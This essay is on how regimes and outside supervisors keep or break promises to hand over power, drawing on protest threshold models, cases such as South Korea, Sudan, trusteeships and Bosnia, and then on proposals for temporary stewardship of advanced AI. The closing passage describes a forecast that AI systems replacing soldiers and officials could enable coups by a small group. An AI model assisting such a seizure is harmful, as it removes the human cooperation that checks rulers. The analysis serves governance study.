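Suppose ten people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the protest would end with one person because nobody would join a protest that small.

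More generally, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share protesting now, then the share protesting at the next step will be F(r). The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second square, that happens when one person in ten is protesting.

Granovetter's own example used 100 people and had the same two results. He warned against inferring a crowd's opinions from its behaviour. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as "a demented troublemaker" among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

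The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) why nobody can see the thresholds in advance. He argued that each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of lying about their views. While the opposition looks weak, people who hate the government praise it, and their neighbours take the praise as real and stay quiet too. A small event can then set off a collapse that seems inevitable afterwards, because people finally say what they had thought all along.

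Iran is Kuran's best example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down.

Chance can make the outcome less sensitive to one person's threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make collective behaviour more predictable. In the second square, if any one of the other nine people joins on impulse, the two protesters are enough to bring in everyone else. If each of the nine has a 5 per cent chance of joining on impulse on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. A protest by all ten is then very likely within a fortnight, though nobody can predict which day it will happen. This assumes that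 people who are tempted to protest keep coming back to the square, which police work hard to prevent.

### Splits at the top and pressure from below

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued in 1986 that moves away from authoritarian rule begin with divisions inside the regime. They used the term "hard-liners" for those who want to keep power by force. Soft-liners may have been just as willing to use repression at first. They become soft-liners as they realise that the regime will soon need some kind of election to justify itself and cannot wait too long before allowing some freedoms (quoted in Biekart 2015).

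Insiders have good reason to worry about how they leave. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) cites figures from the political scientist Michael Miller for the year after leaders lose power. About 2 per cent of those who leave by regular means go to prison or are killed, compared with almost 37 per cent of those who leave irregularly.

The main objection is that insiders often start to worry because of what is happening outside the regime. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, agrees that a completely united regime would be hard to move, but argues that some insiders support an opening mainly in response to the opposition. The first quarrel may not be about democracy. For example, nationalists in a government might fall out with colleagues over free trade, protesters might take advantage, and a reformist faction might appear only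 once the regime was already losing control. Mainwaring thinks something like this happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973.

Workers, especially, may have received too little credit. *Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney, 1995) compared seven transitions in southern Europe and South America between 1976 and 1989. Organised labour explicitly demanded democracy in all of them, and in some its protests helped make the country ungovernable.

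The two accounts are compatible if a regime must split before it falls but protest can cause the split. The order of events still matters for a promised handover, because people waiting for their rulers to leave have some influence over the date if protest can cause a split, but can do little except hope for one if the split has to come first.

### South Korea: a promise of 1961

Major-General Park Chung-hee and his fellow officers overthrew South Korea's elected government on 16 May 1961. In the last of their six published pledges, they promised to hand power to honest new politicians and return to their military duties once their work was done. In August, Park promised to restore civilian government in the summer of 1963.

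As the date for returning South Korea to civilian rule approached, Park Chung-hee changed his mind several times. In February 1963 he said he would not run for president if the civilian parties accepted his conditions. In March he proposed four more years of military rule. The United States, whose aid his government badly needed, objected, and he dropped the proposal in April. At the end of August he retired from the army and became the candidate of a party his intelligence service had organised. He won in October by about 156,000 votes, with 46.6 per cent to 45.1 for his main opponent. The handover was only a few months late, but the civilian who took office was the man who had led the coup.

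Park's rule became harsher as elections became harder for him to win. In 1969 his party changed the constitution to allow him a third term, and in 1971 he beat the opposition's Kim Dae-jung by only eight points. In October 1972 he declared martial law and dissolved the legislature. Under a new constitution, an electoral college chose the president, who could serve any number of terms and in effect picked a third of the legislature. Later decrees made it a crime to criticise this constitution.

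In October 1979 large protests broke out in the southern cities of Busan and Masan, and Park's advisers disagreed about how much force to use. On 26 October his intelligence chief, Kim Jae-gyu, shot him dead at dinner. Kim said he had acted to prevent a massacre and restore democracy, though he was also a personal rival of Park's chief bodyguard, whom he killed too. Protest had deepened the split among the regime's leaders, but another general, Chun Doo-hwan, benefited most. He took control of the army that December. In May 1980 he extended martial law, and troops crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, killing at least 160 civilians and probably many more.

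Chun promised to serve a single seven-year term and leave in February 1988, and he apparently meant to do so. But an electoral college that his party could expect to control would choose his successor. The crisis of 1987 was therefore about whether the handover would be real or nominal.

On 13 April Chun ended talks about changing the constitution until after the 1988 Seoul Olympics. People were already angry about the death of a student, Park Jong-chul, whom police had tortured in January, and in May Catholic priests revealed that officials had covered up who was responsible. On 10 June the ruling party nominated Roh Tae-woo, a former general who had helped Chun seize the army, and demonstrations began in cities across the country. Over the next weeks, office workers joined the students in central Seoul, which made it harder to blame the protests on a radical minority.

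On 19 June Chun prepared to send in the army, then called it off. He had several reasons to hesitate. Seoul could have lost the Olympics after a massacre, the American ambassador had delivered a letter from President Ronald Reagan urging restraint, and some officers did not want another Gwangju. The evidence does not show which reason mattered most, but without the crowds he would not have needed to consider using troops. No military unit changed sides, but the possibility that orders might go wrong seems to have been enough to stop him.

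On 29 June Roh announced that the government would accept a direct presidential election, restore Kim Dae-jung's political rights and loosen its control of the press. This fits the argument in *Conquering and coercing* that nonviolent protest can coerce elites into reform by threatening their survival, even when it does not remove them.

The protests had forced the government to hold an election it might lose, but Roh, the regime's candidate, won it in December with just under 37 per cent of the vote. Protesters could not get the two leading opposition politicians, Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam, to agree on a single candidate. Both ran, and they took 27 and 28 per cent respectively.

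The officers took even longer to return to barracks. Kim Young-sam merged his party with Roh's in 1990 and became president in 1993. He removed members of Chun's private faction from the army's senior posts, 32 years after the coup's leaders promised to return to their duties. An opposition candidate first won the presidency in 1997, when Kim Dae-jung was elected.

### A mutiny in Manila and a bargain in Warsaw

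In the Philippines, soldiers changed sides. Marcos had ruled since 1965, part of the time under martial law. He called an early election for February 1986 and claimed victory over Corazon Aquino, the widow of a murdered opposition leader. About thirty of the operators tabulating the votes walked out, saying their figures did not match the ones on display.

On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, learned that Marcos had discovered a coup plot by officers close to Enrile. Enrile and General Fidel Ramos barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. A loyal army could have overrun them in hours, but Cardinal Jaime Sin asked Catholics over the radio to protect them, and hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue between the camps. The marines sent to attack would not drive their armoured vehicles through the crowd. The next morning a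 helicopter squadron with orders to attack landed inside one camp and joined the rebels. Marcos flew out on 25 February.

*Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy* places the first critical threshold at the point where part of a ruling bloc seeks support outside it. Enrile and Ramos crossed it because they had no other way to survive. The crowd came out because of a stolen election, but without the mutiny it might have had no military units to rally around. Some of the same officers later tried to overthrow Aquino, which suggests that soldiers who have once decided who governs may want to do so again.

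Poland's Communist rulers left through negotiation. The independent trade union Solidarity had about ten million members in 1981, when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law and banned it. New strikes in 1988 persuaded him that the government could not repair the economy without the union's consent. Many party officials disagreed, and the Central Committee agreed to negotiate with Solidarity only after he and several colleagues threatened to resign in January 1989.

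The two sides then negotiated an election that the Communists thought they could survive. The opposition could compete for 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house and all 100 in a new Senate, and both houses would choose the president. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 in the Senate. The reserved seats should still have kept the government in power, but the Communists held only 173 of the 460 seats and depended on smaller parties that had obeyed them for forty years. In August those parties changed sides, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister. Jaruzelski was president until December 1990. He could bargain partly because Moscow no longer threatened to send troops.

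### Where the army stayed: Myanmar and Sudan

Myanmar's army faced a much larger revolt than Marcos did but stayed united. After months of protests, Ne Win resigned in July 1988, and in August huge crowds and a general strike brought down his successor in less than three weeks. On 18 September the army took power directly and regained control by shooting protesters. Its operations that year killed perhaps 3,000 people. The new junta promised to hold a multiparty election and then return to barracks.

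The vote on 27 May 1990 was surprisingly honest. The National League for Democracy won 392 of 485 seats, even though its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, was under house arrest. The old regime's successor party won ten. In July the junta announced that the winners could only help draft a constitution and that it would govern in the meantime. Some officers had said before the vote that a constitution would have to come before any handover, but few voters could have understood that they were choosing a drafting committee. Police arrested dozens of elected members, and the parliament never met.

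Monks in Mandalay protested by refusing alms from soldiers' families, a serious penalty for a Buddhist. In October troops raided more than a hundred monasteries, and the boycott ended. Under the threshold model, one reason no larger movement followed may be that people who had seen soldiers fire into crowds in 1988 would have needed far more people protesting with them before they went out again. The army also needed the public less than most governments do. It had begun selling logging and fishing rights to Thai companies, and later gas. Officers lived apart from civilians and could lose everything if the regime fell. A partly elected government took office two decades later under a constitution that reserved a quarter of parliament for the army, which seized full power again in 2021.

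Protest in Sudan removed the ruler but left the army in power. Demonstrations over bread prices began in December 2018 and soon turned against Omar al-Bashir, who had governed since a coup in 1989. On 6 April 2019 protesters surrounded the army's headquarters in Khartoum, where some junior soldiers protected them from Bashir's security agents. Five days later his generals arrested him and announced that they would rule for two years. The protesters stayed, and the general who made the announcement resigned the next day.

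The generals had given up Bashir to save the rest of the regime. On 3 June security forces attacked the sit-in and killed more than a hundred people. A general strike and another huge march followed, and in August the two sides agreed to share power. A general would chair a joint council for 21 months, then a civilian for 18, followed by an election. A later peace deal with rebel groups lengthened the timetable. In October 2021, shortly before civilians expected to take the chair, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved the government.

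Burhan's timing fit the commitment problem. The generals had accepted the agreement when crowds and strikes threatened them, but they would have had to keep it after the protests had eased. They also controlled a large network of companies that the civilian government wanted to put under the finance ministry, and some could expect to be tried for the June killings. People protested against the coup for more than a year, but Burhan did not give way. The army and its paramilitary ally, the Rapid Support Forces, both had weapons and income that strikes in Khartoum could not cut off, and in April 2023 they went to war with each other over how to merge their troops.

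### How often campaigns succeed

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known attempt to count such cases. In an early version of their data, 59 per cent of nonviolent campaigns for a change of regime succeeded, compared with 27 per cent of violent ones, according to Dahl and Gleditsch. Chenoweth's 2020 figures cover campaigns between 1900 and 2019 to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded.

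A campaign succeeds under this definition if it overthrows the government or wins independence within a year of its peak. Sudan's uprising would therefore count as a success in 2019, regardless of what the generals did later. South Korea's 1987 uprising is harder to classify, because the regime's candidate won the next election. Success under this definition doesn't depend on whether the winners handed power to an elected government.

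Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Only a Moment in Time* that Chenoweth and Stephan's data mostly reserve the violent category for organised armed conflict, so a campaign can involve clashes with police and damage to property and still count as nonviolent. Moving even a few campaigns between categories can change the conclusions.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from as high as 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent since 2010. Only 8 per cent of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, which are smaller and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence.

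Dahl and colleagues tested whether the decline was more than chance. They looked at campaigns that explicitly demanded democratic reforms and used a model in which the effect of protest could vary from year to year. Mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy clearly more likely only from the early 1980s to about 2014, with no reliable effect before or after. About ten of the campaigns that failed since 2010 would have to have succeeded for the recent decline to largely disappear, so it does not depend on one or two failures such as Egypt.

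They also found that changes in the movements' observable characteristics did not match the rise and fall, which counts against Chenoweth's explanation. They suspect that rulers' incentives and the international environment matter more, but have not shown this. The cases of South Korea, the Philippines and Poland all date from the favourable period, so these cases are a poor guide to what a similar crowd could achieve today.

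### Protest before and after a coup

Soldiers who remove an unpopular ruler may be acting on protesters' demands or trying to end the protests. Dahl and Gleditsch examined coup attempts between 1950 and 2019 together with large nonviolent campaigns for regime change, and measured what followed on the 21-point Polity scale. The table adds up their estimates for countries that were not already democracies. It shows the predicted change in Polity score in the year of the events, relative to a year with neither a coup attempt nor a campaign.

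| | No campaign | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No coup attempt | 0 | +1.1 |
| Failed coup attempt | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Successful coup | −1.0 | +1.7 |

The changes look small because they are averages over many cases in which nothing changed. In the model, the effects persist but halve every two years. Over four years, a successful coup without a campaign lowers a country's score by a total of about two points, while a failed coup with a campaign raises it by about six.

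Earlier studies of coups disagreed partly because they combined coups with and without mass protests. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a ruler who faces both divided colleagues and an organised public has more to gain from offering reforms. But the difference between successful and failed coups is uncertain, and a higher democracy score need not mean a handover. Sudan's generals took power in 2019 under the conditions in which Dahl and Gleditsch find a successful coup most promising for democracy.

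### Were the regimes already weak?

Protest movements may tend to form where a regime is already failing, because organisers choose their moment and people join more readily when they expect to win. If so, protest would accompany a regime's collapse without causing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose weak regimes fall 60 per cent of the time and strong ones 10 per cent, whatever their opponents do. If 80 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 30 per cent of violent ones face weak regimes, their success rates will be 50 and 25 per cent. Those rates are almost exactly Chenoweth's figures, even though the choice between violence and nonviolence has no effect in this example.

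Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after accounting for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. Observers also tend to discover a regime's weakness only after it has fallen. Both points are fair, but neither settles the matter. Kuran argues that a regime's real support is hidden, so researchers cannot fully adjust for it.

The objection could also explain some of the recent decline. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade, and the additional ones may have challenged stronger governments. If only half of the campaigns in the example faced weak regimes, 35 per cent would succeed, close to the actual rate since 2010. But the example cannot produce the 8 per cent success rate for violent campaigns, so something else must have changed too.

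The Philippines fits the objection quite well, since its economy had shrunk by about 7 per cent in each of the two years before Marcos fell, and he was seriously ill. South Korea in 1987 does not fit it, because its economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, its army was large and outwardly united, and in April its president had felt secure enough to end the talks on a new constitution.

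## Outside supervision of a handover

The Kuomintang, the Soviet party and Nigeria's Babangida all judged for themselves whether it was time to hand over power. An obvious remedy is to give that judgement to an outsider who gains nothing from the temporary rule. The League of Nations tried this between the world wars and the United Nations after 1945, and a group of governments has been trying a version of it in Bosnia and Herzegovina since the 1990s.

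### The League's mandates and Iraq

After the First World War, the victors took Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. Article 22 of the League's Covenant put their inhabitants under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which were to govern on the League's behalf. It sorted these territories, called mandates, largely by their peoples' supposed readiness for self-government.

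- Class A covered Iraq, Palestine (with Transjordan), Syria and Lebanon. The Covenant provisionally recognised them as independent nations that needed advice "until such time as they are able to stand alone".
- Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies, such as Tanganyika. The ruling power governed them directly, under rules against abuses such as the slave trade.
- Class C covered South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands, which the ruling power could govern as part of its own territory.

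Of the League of Nations mandates, only those in class A had terms that mentioned an end to the mandate. A commission of experts in Geneva examined a yearly report on each territory. Most of its members came from countries that held no mandates, though several of those countries had colonies. The commission could not visit the territories, and people living there had to send petitions through the government they were complaining about.

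When Britain asked to release Iraq, the League had no test for when a mandate should end, so its Council adopted one in September 1931. A territory needed a settled government that could run essential services, the ability to defend its independence, peace within its borders, enough revenue for ordinary needs, and courts that gave everyone equal justice. It also had to guarantee the rights of minorities and foreigners.

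But Britain was already keen to leave. Governing Iraq was expensive, and a 1930 treaty had secured the air bases, troop transit rights and 25-year alliance that Britain most wanted. Several commissioners doubted that Iraq would protect its minorities, but they had no investigators there and relied heavily on British testimony. The British high commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, assured them that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of their confidence.

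Iraq became independent and joined the League on 3 October 1932. The following August its army massacred hundreds of Assyrians, a Christian minority. In 1941, after a coup brought in a government hostile to Britain, British troops invaded and restored a friendly one. So the handover falls somewhere between kept and nominal. Iraqis ran most of their own affairs after 1932, but under a king Britain had installed, and Britain could still overrule them when it cared enough.

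France signed similar treaties with Syria and Lebanon in 1936, but its parliament never ratified them, and the League could not force it to. No other mandate became independent before the Second World War.

### What the United Nations added

The UN Charter replaced mandates with trusteeship and made "self-government or independence" a goal for every trust territory, including those the League had put in its lower classes of mandate. A Trusteeship Council, divided equally between countries that ran trust territories and countries that did not, reviewed the annual reports. Inhabitants could petition the UN directly, and some spoke before the Council. Missions visited each territory, usually every three years.

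This gave the supervisors far better information, although they could still be too cautious. In 1954 a visiting mission suggested that British-run Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable. The next year Julius Nyerere, who led the main nationalist party, went to New York to ask the Council to support independence. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, seven years after the mission's visit.

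The right to petition did little for people whose ruler had a strong reason to ignore them. The United States held its Pacific trust territory as a "strategic area", which put the territory under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. In 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened people on nearby islands, Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued until 1958.

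### Somalia's ten years

Italy lost its colony of Somalia in the Second World War, and the victors could not agree on what to do with it. In November 1949 the UN General Assembly decided that Italy would govern Somalia again for ten years, after which it would become independent. The ten years began when the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement in December 1950. An advisory council of representatives from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in the capital, Mogadishu, so the UN did not have to rely on Italian reports.

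The Somali Youth League, the main nationalist party, had opposed Italy's return. It won the first national election in 1956 and formed a government under Italian supervision. Nobody had to certify that Somalia was ready for independence. Such a requirement could have delayed the handover, because the country still depended on Italian subsidies and its people had not agreed on a script for writing Somali. Independence came on 1 July 1960, five months before the deadline. Somalia's first president lost an election in 1967 and left office peacefully, but the army seized power two years later.

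A fixed date and a resident supervisor were good protection against delay, but Italy also had little reason to stay. It had no empire left to protect and wanted to be accepted again by other governments. A ruler with settlers or a valuable naval base would have been much harder to hold to the same date.

### South Africa refuses

South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, as a class C mandate. In 1946 it asked the UN for permission to annex the territory. The General Assembly refused, and South Africa declined to place the territory under trusteeship. It soon stopped sending reports and gave the territory's white voters seats in its own parliament.

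The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa's mandate over South West Africa was still in force and that South Africa had to keep reporting on the territory, but did not have to place it under UN trusteeship. Ethiopia and Liberia then sued South Africa, and in 1966 the court dismissed their case on its president's casting vote, ruling that they had no standing. That October, the UN General Assembly declared that the mandate had ended. In 1971 the court said South Africa's presence was illegal, but South Africa stayed for nearly two more decades.

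South Africa left Namibia when staying became harder. It was fighting Namibian guerrillas and their Angolan and Cuban allies, its economy was under sanctions, and the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted a settlement. In December 1988 it accepted Namibian independence under an agreement that also sent Cuba's troops home from Angola. Before then the UN had nothing South Africa needed badly enough to make it leave, whereas donors in the 1990s could withhold money from juntas that depended on it.

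The UN mattered much more once South Africa had agreed to leave Namibia. South African officials ran the November 1989 election, but the UN's representative, Martti Ahtisaari, had to be satisfied at every stage that it was fair. Thousands of UN staff and troops watched it. The guerrillas' party, SWAPO, won 57 per cent of the vote, and Namibia became independent in March 1990.

### Colonies that nobody supervised

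Many colonies without UN supervision became independent at about the same time as the trust territories. Of the 17 African countries that gained independence in 1960, only Cameroon, Togo and Somalia came out of trusteeship. The table compares trust territories with other possessions of the same rulers.

| Ruler | Trust territory | Other possessions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tanganyika, 1961 | Uganda, 1962; Kenya, 1963 |
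| France | Togo and Cameroon, 1960 | Senegal, Ivory Coast and ten others in Africa, 1960 |
| Belgium | Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 | Congo, 1960 |
| Australia | New Guinea, 1975 | Papua, 1975 |

Supervised territories did not consistently gain independence before other colonies. Nationalist movements, the expense of resisting them and the weakness of European powers after the Second World War were enough to free most colonies, and much of Africa was already independent by December 1960, when the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 1514. Despite all this, Portugal fought to keep its African colonies until its dictatorship fell in 1974.

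The comparison may understate the effect of supervision, because that effect could spread to territories that were not supervised. British Somaliland, which had no UN deadline, became independent five days before Somalia and then united with it. Britain might well have moved more slowly if Somalia had not had a deadline for independence. People in a neighbouring colony could also see a trust territory's progress and demand the same.

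Togo gives better evidence that outside supervision had an effect. In 1956 France gave Togo limited autonomy and held a referendum in which voters approved ending the trusteeship. The General Assembly refused to end the trusteeship on those terms and got France to accept a UN-supervised election. Sylvanus Olympio's party, which wanted full independence, won that election in April 1958 and defeated the government that France favoured. Togo became independent in the same year as its neighbours, so the UN may not have changed the date. But it blocked what looked like a nominal handover and helped Togolese voters choose who would take over.

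### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia is a harder test because the outsider supervising the transfer of power also holds power. The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a three-year war and left the country with two self-governing entities: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) or Croats. Bosnians elect their own governments, but a foreign diplomat, the High Representative, can impose laws and remove officials under the "Bonn powers", according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). He reports to the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), whose members include the United States, several European governments, the European Union and Turkey, according to Daily Sabah's *International community shouldn't experiment with Bosnia* (2026).

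The Board first tried to close the office by setting a date. "We have decided to close the Office," the High Representative told reporters (OHR, *High Representative's statement following the meeting of the Peace Implementation Council*, 2006). The office was to close on 30 June 2007, but the Board kept the right to review the decision first (PIC Steering Board, 2006). In February 2007 the Board declined to confirm the closure, relying on the High Representative's own assessment of the country, and set a new target of 30 June 2008 (PIC Steering Board, 2007).

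In February 2008 the Board replaced the date with conditions, as Sun Yat-sen had done in 1924. The table lists the requirements in the PIC Steering Board's *Declaration by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2008) and their status in April 2026, which comes mainly from OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026).

| Requirement | State in April 2026 |
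|---|---|
| Settle who owns state property, and who owns defence property (two objectives) | No progress on state property; a full settlement "highly unlikely" soon |
| Carry out the arbitration award on Brčko, a district that both entities had claimed | Generally positive |
| Fiscal sustainability | Fragile; state institutions were again on temporary financing |
| Rule of law | No progress on two laws about judges and courts |
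| Sign an association agreement with the European Union | Done in June 2008 |
| Satisfy the Board that Bosnia fully complies with Dayton | Not met |

The Board itself judges whether the last requirement has been met and whether a property settlement is "acceptable and sustainable". For the rule of law, however, it named three tests in 2008: a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for the justice system. Bosnia adopted all three within the year, but this did not fulfil the objective, which the office now measures by other laws.

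OHR blames the delay on gridlock among Bosnia's main parties, which is largely true. But the conditions also let any party with enough votes to block a property law keep the office open. The Republika Srpska government, which wants the office closed, says the conditions have no legal legitimacy, according to RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026).

Christian Schmidt, the last full High Representative, announced his resignation in May 2026. The Board appointed his American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative, but missed its own 14 July deadline for finding a successor. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that the European members rejected the candidate backed by Washington and Italy, while Washington would not support the one backed by Germany and France. The Board met again on 1 and 2 December without agreeing on a successor, and Crishock said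 he would stay until it did, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. He also urged progress on the 2008 conditions, which remain in force.

### Does the office prevent what it is waiting for?

One argument for keeping the office is that Bosnians can't get some things done without it. In 1998 a High Representative imposed a common licence plate, which made it safer to drive between the entities because nobody could tell which one a car came from. In February 2026 the finance minister was holding up money for voter-identification equipment, and Schmidt had to intervene to release it. He also reports that absent members deny the upper house of parliament a quorum, which holds up every law the lower house has recently passed. In *The political crisis in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a statement to the Security Council, the British diplomat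 Jennifer MacNaughtan called the High Representative's role "vital and legitimate".

Opponents reply that the office makes Bosnian politicians less willing to settle their own disputes. Serbia's delegate argued in May 2026 that politicians have less incentive to compromise while they rely on outside intervention, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says* (2026). Serbia is hardly neutral, but Mondo's *HDZ BiH i HDZ 1990* reports that the main Croat parties also want the office closed and domestic politicians to take responsibility.

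An example with invented numbers shows when the opponents would be right. Two parties each value a compromise at 5. A law imposed from outside would be worth 8 to the first party and 2 to the second. Deadlock would be worth 0 to the first party and 6 to the second, which wants the common state to fail.

| Chance that the High Representative imposes a law | Value of holding out, first party | Value of holding out, second party | Result |
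|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (office closed) | 0 | 6 | The second party refuses |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4.4 | Both compromise |
| 80% | 6.4 | 2.8 | The first party refuses |

If the second party also gained nothing from deadlock, closing the office would produce a compromise. So the dispute is partly about whether some leaders benefit from deadlock. Schmidt says they do, and that those who want to move powers from the state to the entities cite the deadlock as evidence that Bosnia is not viable. He was defending his own office, but high representatives used their powers sparingly for most of the 2010s, and the parties did not settle state property then either.

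Using the powers heavily has not worked well lately. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years for defying Schmidt's decisions, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). His party's candidate narrowly won the election to replace him, after officials had annulled some results for fraud. Crishock has narrower powers, which the analyst Adi Ćerimagić, in European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026), describes as limited to protecting existing decisions and the Dayton Agreement, and only with the Board's explicit political support.

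The Board's members have interests in Bosnia, though they do not profit from governing it as Nigeria's officers did from governing Nigeria. They also disagree. The United States wants a successor with a much smaller role, while Germany, France and Britain want a strong office, and Russia wants the office closed at once.

Because the office has no fixed term, such disagreement keeps it open. The European Union's military force in Bosnia has a fixed term, which the Security Council renewed for twelve months on 30 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026). Without that vote, the force's authority would have lapsed the next day.

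Lord Geidt, a British peer, has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). The Board reviewed its closing dates of 2007 and 2008 and let both pass, so the new deadline would need to take effect without another Board decision.

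## What carries over to those who would hold advanced AI in trust

Nobody yet holds advanced AI on the world's behalf with a set date for giving it up, as Italy held Somalia, so any claim about how such a steward would behave is a forecast or an inference from other cases. But several writers have proposed some form of temporary control, and readers can check the terms of those proposals as Hu Shi and Luo Longji checked the Kuomintang's.

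### The proposals and their terms

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the best-known version of a waiting period in *The Precipice* (2020). In passages quoted in *What is existential security*, he proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end civilisation, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. He set no length for the reflection, and thought people could act before finishing it if they were confident enough of the broad direction before each irreversible step. He did not say who would judge that confidence. He also did not propose that anyone rule in the meantime, so the Long Reflection would become tutelage only if some group took charge of it.

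Such a group would need a way to stop others from acting first. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. Bostrom was defining a possibility rather than promising a handover, so he gave no end date, condition, certifier or recipient. A world democracy whose leaders can lose elections would fit the definition. But if a small group ran the singleton, the power to prevent threats to its supremacy would also let it block a handover.

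Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has published much more definite terms in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty for a project run by the United States and eight allies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's approval to train the most powerful models. The arrangement is explicitly interim, with "definitive arrangements" due five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The note is work in progress, and its author expects to be wrong about many specifics.

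The draft gives a date for new terms but does not specify who should then hold power. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent, so the other members could not change the treaty without American consent. The draft also has no provision for what happens if the members miss the date. When China's 1935 deadline passed, the Kuomintang's authority continued, and the same could happen here.

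Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, the dominant country, kept a promise that its control would be temporary. In 1964 it obtained 60.1 per cent of the votes in return for a commitment to renegotiate later. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company that had run the system. But the United States had wanted other countries' goodwill in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and it needed ground stations on their territory. It was also giving up control of a communications network, which is much easier than giving up a government.

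Forethought has also outlined a shorter arrangement, in which the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month while countries drafted treaties. The pause would start when a panel of experts decided that AI had begun to cause an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid acceleration of technological progress.

In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed a different approach, Plan A, in *AI 2040*. The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no single steward would hold the technology. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed restricting the most powerful systems until "experts and policymakers are confident" of their safety.

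| Proposal | End date | Condition | Certifier | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's Long Reflection | None | Enough confidence before each irreversible step | Not named | None, as nobody rules in the meantime |
| Restriction described in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | None | Confidence that the systems are safe | Unspecified experts and policymakers | Not named |
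| Forethought, international project | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | None beyond the arrival of AGI | An expert committee, if needed | Not named; members would agree new terms |
| Forethought, convention | One month, extendable | None for ending the pause | A panel that decides when it starts | Whoever the new treaties name |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2040, in its scenario | Years of work on safety first | Governments would enforce the limits | Many companies and countries from the start |

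In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer promise. He told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board, but he set no date. At the end of 2025 OpenAI still had no such board.

### When rulers need fewer people

The most important historical finding here is that rulers need other people's cooperation. Pinochet's fellow commanders would not sign his decree in 1988, and Marcos's marines would not drive through a crowd in 1986. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence. They forecast that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate.

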